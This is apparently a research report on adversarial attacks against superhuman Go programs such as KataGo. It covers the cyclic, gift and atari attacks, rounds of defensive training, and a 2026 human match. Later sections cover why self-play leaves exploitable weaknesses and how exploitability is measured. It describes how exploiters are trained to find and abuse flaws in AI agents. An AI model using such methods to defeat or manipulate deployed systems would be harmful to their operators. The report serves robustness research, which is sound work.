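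Training this adversary took 2,223 V100 days, or 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent, won 94 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The 14 per cent figure may be too high, because it rests on a minimum estimate of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) gives a later estimate of 10 per cent.

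### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wang and colleagues report Wu's explanation that information about a group's liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone. On a ring, it can travel all the way round, and the network cannot detect that it has returned to a point already counted. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

The researchers tested part of this idea by breaking rings with the smallest possible change. In one position from a real game, they swapped the colour of a single stone, which altered neither the best move nor the safety of any group and changed the score by at most one point. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of one late layer, the same channels that later training on ring positions changed. So the network does respond to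 the ring itself. The idea that it counts liberties twice is still a hypothesis, and the fault may begin in an earlier layer.

### A novice beats the adversary, and a human beats KataGo

The cyclic adversary is a poor Go player. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the online Go server KGS, which ranked it around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have made much difference.

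KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues expected such cycles to become rarer as play approaches perfection. The result does not contradict them outright, because the adversary and the novice are both weak players. But it means a program's record against strong opponents is a poor guide to how it will do against a weak one trained against it.

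Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was predicting the moves of the wrong opponent throughout.

People transferred the attack to other programs better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the game records and then played the attack himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the server's top-ranked KataGo bot, which was unaffiliated with the researchers. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. He beat the KGS bot again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since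 used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He chose the positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. He later added positions that online players had found, and the share of games grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

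KataGo's new networks stopped the original adversary. By May 2023 it won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched just 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days against the new networks, and its win rate returned to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a different part of the board. The retraining also reduced its win rate against the old KataGo from 97 to 56 per cent.

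That left open whether KataGo only needed more training on the new positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested networks from December 2023 and May 2024, each with more than twice as much of this training. The table gives each attacker's win rate at three search budgets and its total compute as a share of KataGo's.

| KataGo network | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute share |
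|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| May 2024 | Large cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |

The "continuous" adversary is named for its curriculum, which raised the difficulty in small steps. It was the 2023 adversary with further training, and it won in the same general way.

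The gift attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, and it does not need a ring. KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two, and then needs to take one back. The adversary has arranged the board so that taking it back would illegally repeat an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The sacrifice would have gained KataGo nothing under other rules either. Deeper search weakens the gift attack faster than it weakens the cyclic attacks.

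Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from a very early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to make rings. Starting from the finished adversary tends to produce another ring attack, so the starting point affects which weaknesses a test finds.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to another cyclic adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. Nearly a year and a half of training on example attacks had made KataGo safe from those attacks, but not from new ones of the same kind.

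### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions contain only the attacks that people have already seen, so Tseng and colleagues tried to generate new attacks automatically. They took the 2022 KataGo network and its cyclic adversary and trained them in turn. In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. After the humanoid games, Gleave and colleagues had suggested training against a growing pool of adversaries, and this is the closest test of that idea in Go. Each victim played only the newest adversary, but its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds.

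The final victim beat the original adversary and the eight from earlier rounds. The ninth-round adversary, trained against the final victim, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Training it took 26 per cent of the compute used to train the victim, a larger share than the attacks on KataGo's official networks needed. It used another variation of the ring, around a very small inner group. These variations hardly matter to a human defender, but victims that had learned to handle one ring did not reliably handle the next.

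The researchers also trained an adversary that had never played against any of the intermediate victims. They started it from the early adversary that had not learned to make rings, but it still found a cyclic attack. They named this the atari attack because it leaves many of the adversary's stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring also contains "bamboo joints", two facing pairs of stones with a gap between them, which the adversary threatens to split. The atari attack won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits with less than 5 per cent of the victim's compute. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, so the defence had some effect against an attacker with little compute.

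Some of the victims from the middle rounds had looked robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly, but the ninth-round adversary beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, which means a failed attack is weak evidence of a sound defence. The defensive training also seems to have made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the undefended 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits.

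Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues see some hope in this, because a victim could train against many more attacks if varied ones took less compute to generate, though nobody knows how many would be enough.

### A different kind of network

All the vulnerable programs with public designs used convolutional neural networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network learns a local procedure for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this procedure fails on larger groups. If so, an architecture that relates distant points directly might avoid the problem.

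Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from across the whole board in a single layer. The program learned only from games against itself, using 563 V100 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of the top humans with 32,768 search visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only on KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely candidate.

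However, the further training for this attack took about 409 V100 days, nearly three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer itself. The transformer was also a much smaller project than KataGo, and the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would evaluate rings correctly. They mention that another group's hybrid of the two architectures resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable.

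None of the three defences held against a newly trained adversary, although they made attacks require more compute and usually lowered the adversary's win rate at high search budgets. They failed more clearly by the standard of Tseng and colleagues, who call a program human-robust if an opponent cannot make it commit losing blunders that a human would avoid. Every defended program still made such blunders, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks without computer help.

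### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so these tests do not show how a current KataGo would fare against a new attack. KataGo lost a public match to a human in July 2026, but the games look quite unlike the cyclic attack.

Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean professional ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, so he began with two black stones on the board. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. The time limits also favoured him. According to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours a game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

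PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine and others had beaten it by 2023 with the cyclic attack. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) makes the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

In the second game, Shin played to protect his lead. 羊城晚报 values the two stones at about 17 points and says he chose the "flying dagger", a long and complicated opening sequence, to fill the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He then tried to avoid fights. Wang and colleagues list the flying dagger among the old weaknesses of Go programs, but Wu had dealt with it in KataGo by adding a large collection of its variations to the training. The third game had no fierce fighting in the middle either, according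 to 信報財經新聞, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Neither newspaper mentions a captured ring or a sudden collapse by KataGo.

The scores also suggest that KataGo's ordinary play was strong. In the two games it lost, Shin's lead shrank from about 17 points to 4.5 in the second game and from 18.5 to 11.5 in the third, so he won because of the handicap. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

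## Why does training against oneself leave such weaknesses?

KataGo and the MuJoCo fighters learned by playing against themselves or older copies, and they lost to opponents that were poor players by ordinary standards. Researchers have suggested three causes. A self-taught policy may cycle, forgetting how to beat old opponents as it learns to beat new ones. It may never encounter in training the positions where it errs. Or its network may have learned a rule that works in ordinary games but fails elsewhere. All three can operate together, but they lead to different predictions, and the evidence from Go helps distinguish them.

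### Chasing the latest opponent

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts with "always rock" and at each step switches to the best response to its current policy. It moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and the cycle repeats forever. Each policy wins every game against its predecessor, which would look like constant progress on a chart, but loses every game to the policy of two steps earlier. Every policy in the cycle has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Self-play relies on the assumption that a policy that beats the latest one also beats the earlier ones, which is false in this game.

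The same problem occurs in larger games. Balduzzi and colleagues found that self-play did far worse than methods that train against a population in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) reports that the developers of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, described self-play as forgetful and had their agents play all previous versions to avoid cycles. The MuJoCo runner also forgot how to cope with the ordinary blocker after it was retrained against the adversary alone.

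### The average policy and the last one

The rock-paper-scissors learner never settles on one policy, but it has spent a third of its time on each move. A player who picks one of its past policies at random before each game is therefore playing the equilibrium.

That is partly luck, because in the version of the game where scissors doubles the stakes, the learner still goes from rock to paper to scissors, but the optimal mix is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Against the even mix, a player who always chooses rock loses one point to paper a third of the time and wins two points from scissors a third of the time, for an average gain of a third of a point per game.

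Guaranteeing convergence to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games requires a learning rule other than plain self-play. In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones, and this average converges. Perez Nieves and colleagues list plain self-play as a solver only for potential games, a class that excludes rock-paper-scissors. In a potential game, one shared quantity rises whenever a player improves its own payoff.

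Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, studied learners that shift gradually towards the actions that have paid best so far. They measured each player's regret, which is how much more it would have earned on average by playing the best fixed policy in hindsight. After time t, the regret is at most a constant divided by t. In a two-player zero-sum game, write π̄ and σ̄ for the players' average policies and u for the first player's payoff. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs that the players actually earned cancel:

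Regret₁ + Regret₂ = max over π of u(π, σ̄) − min over σ of u(π̄, σ) = NashConv(π̄, σ̄)

As the regrets shrink, the average policies therefore approach equilibrium, but the current policies may not. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that if some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, play from almost any starting point repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to that point. A quantity that behaves like a distance from equilibrium stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer. The current policies can converge only if the game has a single, deterministic equilibrium.

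The theorem covers only one family of learning rules in continuous time, and some regularised forms of self-play are designed to make the last policy converge, not just the average. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) showed that average policies can also fail to reach equilibrium when the payoffs change periodically.

The guarantee is of little help for a program like KataGo, because people play against one network, usually the latest, rather than an average over its training history. The learners in the theorem also find out at every moment what each of their actions would have earned, while a Go program learns only from the games it plays.

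### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

How far a learner can go round in circles depends on how much of the game is cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem splits any symmetric zero-sum game into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from human preferences, gives a formula for the split. Each policy's rating f(π) is its average payoff against the whole population. Then

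- transitive part = f(π) − f(σ)
- cyclic part = u(π, σ) − [f(π) − f(σ)]

For a given population, this is the only split in which the cyclic part averages zero for every policy. Any other ratings that met this condition could differ from f only by the same constant for every policy, and that constant cancels when one rating is subtracted from another.

We can compare three policies from the earlier example: the champion that favours rock, one policy that favours scissors, and pure paper. If we include each policy's draw against itself, the champion averages (0 + 0.16 − 0.4)/3 = −0.08 against the three, the scissors policy averages +0.08, and paper averages 0.

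| Pairing | Payoff to the first | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion against scissors policy | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| Scissors policy against paper | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Paper against champion | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Most of this small game is a cycle, and the champion has the lowest rating. When the population includes all nine scissors policies, the champion has the highest rating, about 0.09. The split therefore depends on the population as well as the game. Elo ratings have a similar problem. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding near-copies of an agent can quickly make Elo's predictions worse.

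A game can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues consider three players, A, B and C. A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C nearly every time. These results are transitive, but B's average is better than A's, so Elo can rank B first. The formula above does the same and assigns the discrepancy to the cyclic part. Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games are largely of this type, transitive but not additive. A large cyclic part is therefore weak evidence that self-play will cycle.

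### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues compare the strategies in a game to a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles at that strength. The top is narrow at both ends because few strategies lose to everything and few play almost perfectly. The enormous cycles they proved exist in Go belong in the wide middle. In this picture, a program that starts strong, for example by imitating humans or using search, has fewer cycles to deal with.

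"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" derives how large a population must be to guarantee that it keeps improving. In the simplest case, the game has finitely many strategies arranged in layers. Every strategy beats all strategies in lower layers, so cycles occur only within a layer. From bottom to top, the layers get larger and then smaller. Training keeps the population at a fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all the current members. The population is certain to keep climbing if it is at least as large as the highest layer it has reached. If it is still below the largest layer, the guarantee requires it to be at least as large as that layer.

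The reason is that a newcomer that beats every current member cannot come from a lower layer than the best of them. It can come from the same layer, but only a limited number of times if the population has room for the whole layer. Suppose rock, paper and scissors form one layer, and a fourth move beats all three. A population of one can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. If the population holds both rock and paper, scissors cannot join because it loses to rock, so the only acceptable newcomer is the fourth move. The theorem's condition calls for a population of three here, so it is sufficient but not always necessary.

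Real games do not have such tidy layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues also proved a version of the result for Nash clusters. The strategies in an equilibrium of the whole game form the first cluster, those in an equilibrium of the remaining strategies form the second, and so on. If a population contains an entire cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must come from a stronger cluster.

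Both results assume that training can always find a strategy that beats the whole population if one exists. Neither can be used to choose a population size in practice, because calculating the width of the layers would require searching the entire game, which would be enough to solve the game directly.

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games: noughts and crosses, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 × 3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they generated about 1,000 players from search programs of varying depth, including some designed to lose. All nine games had the expected shape, but Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, did not have it.

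They then simulated training on these tables of results, repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best strategy in almost every case. No population size was enough in a purely cyclic game, while a population of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

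This is limited evidence about superhuman play. The Go boards were tiny, and the StarCraft players came from AlphaStar's own training, where each new agent had learned to beat the earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this skews the sample. The board-game samples also didn't include any player trained to exploit another, which is how researchers found the weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence against the expectation that games become nearly transitive at high skill. KataGo, its adversary and a human novice beat one another in a cycle, so a Nash clustering of just those three would put a superhuman program and a novice in the same cluster.

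### Positions that self-play does not reach

In self-play, an error affects a program's results only in games where the relevant position comes up. In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Even if misjudging a ring always lost the game, correcting the fault would raise KataGo's win rate in self-play by less than 0.1 percentage points. But an opponent that steers towards rings can win nearly every game by exploiting the same fault.

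Self-play may reinforce the mistake. KataGo's value head learns from the results of games between copies of the same network. If the network rates a vulnerable ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it, so the ring survives and the result appears to confirm the rating. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also suggests that playing only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

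The best evidence for this explanation is that Wu changed KataGo's predictions by changing the positions it trained on, while keeping the same learning method. He began a few tenths of a per cent of games with rings already on the board, and within two months the predictions had shifted dramatically in many such positions.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) also found a varied set of weaknesses in TiZero, a strong trained policy for a football simulator. It searched for starting positions in which TiZero did badly compared with reference policies, repeatedly altering the positions and keeping the most damaging one for each area of the pitch. These weaknesses matter in a match only if an opponent can create such positions.

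### A faulty rule that search inherits

Lack of practice explains why nothing corrected the error, but not why the network made it. In the MuJoCo games, too, opponents that moved at random or went limp were unfamiliar to the victims, yet they seldom won except in Kick and Defend.

Wu's idea that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once suggests why self-play leaves such weaknesses. A correct count needs a record of which stones have already been counted. A running total without that record needs less memory and works about as well for groups that branch like a tree, and its errors on large rings almost never matter in ordinary games. The network handles small rings correctly because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole ring.

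Wu tested this by editing positions. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the group inside stayed surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group. He was more than 70 per cent confident that the combination of network design and scarce data was the main reason. He also found that the Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo networks badly misjudged the same kind of position. A transformer later failed too, which is further evidence that networks with different designs make similar errors.

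Search does not remove the error, because it relies on the same network to choose and score positions. Unless the search reaches the capture of the ring, it averages mistaken scores. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which the ring was captured three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake. KataGo found none of the winning moves with 1,600 visits and five with 500,000. It missed the sixth with a million visits but found it with 2.5 million.

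### Why cycling alone does not explain the Go results

Forgetting can explain a weakness only if the program once lacked it, and there is no sign that KataGo could ever handle large rings before Wu added them to its training. Forgetting would also be unlikely to leave separate programs with the same weakness.

The nine rounds of attack and defence test for cycling more directly. Victims using a little search usually kept beating earlier adversaries, and adversaries kept beating earlier victims. If the two sides had been going in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, later victims should have started losing to early adversaries again. The victims' training data included old games, which would have helped them keep beating earlier adversaries, but the adversaries had no such help.

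A participant in the online discussion suggested that a faulty network could itself cause cycling. A program that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to rings in another, and forget how to avoid the first while learning to avoid the second. The nine rounds support only part of this account, because the victims remained vulnerable to new kinds of ring but did not forget the old ones.

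KataGo's weaknesses changed during its ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found that the attack on the final network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack on that early version failed against both later versions. Cycling could produce this pattern, but so could a program that replaces old errors with new ones as it improves.

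The right remedy depends on the cause. Keeping old opponents in the training pool protects a learner against forgetting, but it would have taught KataGo about rings only if one of those opponents had been able to attack them.

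## How can exploitability be measured, and what does cross-play add?

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games. In large games, they build the strongest opponent they can against a policy and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. Cross-play pits existing policies from separate training runs or methods against one another. It takes less compute because it needs no new opponent, and it tests a policy against many kinds of rival, but it can miss a weakness that an opponent built to exploit that policy would find.

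### Exact calculation in small games

A program finds an exact best response by working backwards from the end of the game. In games with hidden information, such as poker, a player must choose the same action in all situations it can't tell apart. The program therefore groups those situations, weights each by the probability that the opponent's fixed policy leads there, and picks the action with the highest weighted average payoff.

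Computing exploitability exactly requires a program to visit the whole game. For Leduc poker this takes about 30 microseconds, according to Timbers and colleagues. It is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed and there are about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version has about 10^160.

### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced the local best response, a substitute for an exact best response that takes little computation in no-limit poker. It plays ordinary hands against a bot without seeing the bot's cards, but it can look up how likely the bot is to take each action with any given hand. After each of the bot's actions, it multiplies the probability of each possible hand by the probability that the bot would take that action with that hand, then rescales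 the results to add up to one.

It then looks one action ahead and assumes that, unless the bot folds at once, both players will check or call until the end. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the cost of calling and w the chance of winning at the end. Then

value of calling = w × P − (1 − w) × c

For a raise of a chips, let f be the chance that the bot folds and w′ the chance of beating the hands with which it stays in:

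value of raising = f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

Folding is worth zero, and the program takes whichever action is worth most.

Suppose a bot bets 50 chips into a pot of 50, so P is 100 and c is 50. The bot is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and it always bets the strong one. The local best response holds a hand of intermediate strength. If the bot bluffs with a quarter of its weak hands, one bet in five is a bluff, so calling is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20 and folding is better. If it bluffs with all of its weak hands, half its bets are bluffs and calling is worth 25. Calling breaks even when the bot bluffs with half its weak hands, and a bot that bluffs more often than that loses chips.

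The local best response is a legal poker strategy, so on average it cannot win more than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, though the winnings measured in a finite test also depend on the luck of the cards.

The leading bots of the time grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and approximated an equilibrium of this simplified game. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, less than 0.024 big blinds a hand separated the top three (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). The local best response won more than three big blinds a hand from each of four such bots, including those in second and third place, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. Most of the bots' losses came from the grouping of hands, since the method won nearly as much when it used only bet sizes included in the bots'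 simplified games.

The estimates also depend on which actions the method is allowed to take. With 56 bet sizes throughout the hand, it won 0.76 big blinds a hand from Slumbot, the runner-up. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 3.76. Having fewer options helped because the method is greedy and tends to bet heavily before it has learned much about the bot's cards.

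The bound was useless in one case, where Lisý and Bowling tested a bot that distinguished every hand but was built with only a few bet sizes. Limited to those sizes, the local best response lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, although an exact best response under the same limit would have won 0.09. That test alone might have suggested that the bot was close to perfect, but with 56 bet sizes the local best response won 2.4 big blinds a hand.

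### Searching for a best response

The assumption that both players will call to the end makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns which moves are promising against the policy being tested and how good each position is. The network guides a tree search like KataGo's. Before each simulated continuation, the search draws the opponent's hidden cards from the exact probabilities implied by the opponent's policy and actions so far, rather than using the real cards. A search that could see the real cards might win more than a best response can, so its result would no longer be a lower bound on exploitability.

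Timbers and colleagues compared the two methods on three simple policies in a reduced form of Texas hold'em, where the exact exploitability is known. The table shows the share of that exploitability each method found.

| Policy under test | Local best response | Search with a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always call | 99.1% | 69% |
| Random play | 64.6% | 98.9% |

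The local best response does well against "always call" because its assumption about the opponent is correct in that case. Beating random play requires planning several actions ahead, which the local best response doesn't do. Both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, so a tester can run both and keep the higher number.

In Leduc poker, the search found 93 per cent of the exact exploitability of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation, so the method is worth using only where exact calculation is infeasible. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day.

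In Go, the search learned to beat the team's own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games, by exploiting the way computer rules count dead stones. This exploit took much longer to learn when AlphaZero searched more, but it worked at every level of search. The pass attack on KataGo later used the same kind of weakness.

In chess, the search beat a version of AlphaZero from early in training but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure is poor evidence that the later versions were hard to exploit. Even the finished agent could not beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, above difficulty level 5, so stronger opponents almost certainly existed.

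### Trained exploiters

An exploiter trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, like the adversarial policies that beat the MuJoCo runners, only needs to play games against the policy being tested. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) used one in *VGC-Bench* to test agents for the official tournament format of Pokémon. Each player brings a team of six creatures, picks four for the battle, and gives orders to two at a time without knowing the opponent's orders. Angliss and colleagues trained agents to play with 1, 3, 10 or 30 different teams. The best one-team agent won matches against a player who had qualified for the World Championships.

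They then froze the highest-rated agent from each of the four groups and trained an exploiter against it. After three million training steps, the exploiters won about 100 per cent of games against all four.

The exploiters began as copies of a policy trained to imitate human players. This was meant to avoid a shortage of early wins, a problem that a curriculum had solved for the KataGo attackers. The imitating policy was weak, and had won only 4 of 100 games against the best one-team agent. Angliss and colleagues report a similar result, on a smaller scale, from human testing, where strong players could adapt and beat the agent after enough games in a row.

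A low result can therefore mean a sound policy or a poor exploiter. Results for two policies are comparable only if the exploiters had the same training budget, similar starting points and equal access to the policies they attacked. Even then, a starting point may work better against one policy than the other. In Go, for example, attackers that started from an early version of the cyclic adversary found the gift attack. Trying several exploiters and reporting the best is sensible if the tester measures the best one again on new games, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

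### Building a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix has a row and a column for every policy, and each cell holds the row policy's average result against the column policy. If the two seats differ, each pair plays in both and the results are averaged:

U(i, j) = ½ × [payoff to i against j when i moves first + payoff to i against j when i moves second]

The rows should include several runs of each training method, because runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, can produce quite different policies. The rows should also include different methods, since runs of one method may share a weakness.

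In Pokémon battles, Angliss and colleagues played eleven agents against one another, with 100 games per pair. One agent was trained by double oracle, which repeatedly trains a new version of the agent against an equilibrium mixture of earlier versions. It beat an agent trained by fictitious play by 62 games to 38 but lost all 100 games to a program that follows hand-written rules.

### Average and worst-case scores

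In their work on rock-paper-scissors programs, Lanctot and colleagues summarised each row of such a matrix with three numbers. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, a paper on game-playing programs written by language models, define them as follows:

- population return = average of u(π, σ) over every σ in the pool
- within-population exploitability = −(lowest u(π, σ) for any σ in the pool)
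- aggregate score = population return − within-population exploitability

The next table applies them to three of the one-team Pokémon agents, using the win counts of Angliss and colleagues. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and each agent is scored against the other ten.

| Agent | Average wins | Fewest wins against any opponent | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
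|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, started from human imitation | 76% | 17% | 0.51 | 0.66 | −0.15 |
| Fictitious play, started from scratch | 73% | 38% | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Double oracle, started from scratch | 48% | 0% | −0.05 | 1.00 | −1.05 |

The first agent has the best average of all eleven and is the one that won matches against the World Championships player. But it lost 83 of 100 games to the second agent, whose average is almost as good and whose worst result is much better. With 100 games per pair, each win rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. An error of that size could change the order of the averages, but it is too small to explain the difference between the two agents' worst win rates, 17 and 38 per cent.

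An agent can also limit its worst loss by playing too safely. Hennes and colleagues report that, against the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, an agent using Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning method, never lost more than 8.6 points on average in a 1,000-round match, but its population return was −0.5. An agent that used a language model to predict its opponent's next move lost up to 46 points to one program but had a population return of +201. The aggregate score strongly favours the second agent, 155 to −9. That score weights the average and the worst result equally, a choice that does not follow from game theory.

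### How copies distort an Elo rating

Elo turns the whole matrix into one number per agent. With ratings r(i) and r(j), the predicted chance that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^(−[r(i) − r(j)]/400))

Suppose three agents beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, with each winning 90 per cent of its games against one opponent and 10 per cent against the other. All three average 50 per cent and receive the same Elo rating, so Elo wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair.

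Adding two more copies of rock changes the averages even though no agent plays differently. Paper now faces three opponents that it beats 90 per cent of the time and one that it beats 10 per cent of the time, so its average win rate rises to 70 per cent. The average for scissors falls to 30 per cent.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle at the values where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For these five agents, paper is rated 120 points above the rocks, and scissors 120 points below them.

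| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Paper against rock | 90% | 67% |
| Rock against scissors | 90% | 67% |
| Paper against scissors | 10% | 80% |

Paper now looks like the strongest agent and a clear favourite against scissors, even though scissors beats it nine times in ten. A developer could accidentally produce the same effect by saving many similar versions of one agent and rating them together.

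Balduzzi and colleagues found the same problem among real programs when they compared two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an older program, Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with only a policy network in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 per cent. Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

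One remedy, multidimensional Elo, gives each agent more than one number. In its simplest version, agent i has a rating and two coordinates, a(i) and b(i), and the formula adds a(i)b(j) − b(i)a(j) to the difference in ratings. This term changes sign when the agents swap places, so it can represent a cycle. The formula predicted the right favourite in all three Go pairings, though one with more adjustable numbers would be expected to fit the same results better. Copies of an agent can still distort the ratings, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*.

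### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues use Nash averaging to deal with copies of agents. They define a second game in which two players each choose an agent to enter in a match. A player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their agent wins, so an even match is worth zero. This game has an equilibrium, a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. Each agent's score is its average payoff against that mixture.

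With one rock, one paper and one scissors, the equilibrium gives each a third of the weight, and all three score zero. If there are three rocks, they share a third of the weight. Any division of that third among them is an equilibrium, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even one, which gives each rock a ninth. Paper and scissors keep their thirds, and adding the copies leaves every score at zero.

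The rock-paper-scissors champion from the start of this report beats the other nine policies in the original pool, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on the champion and Nash averaging ranks it first. When pure paper joins the pool, plain averages still rank the champion first, but Nash averaging, applied to the same average payoffs, rates all eleven policies equal because the champion is now part of a cycle.

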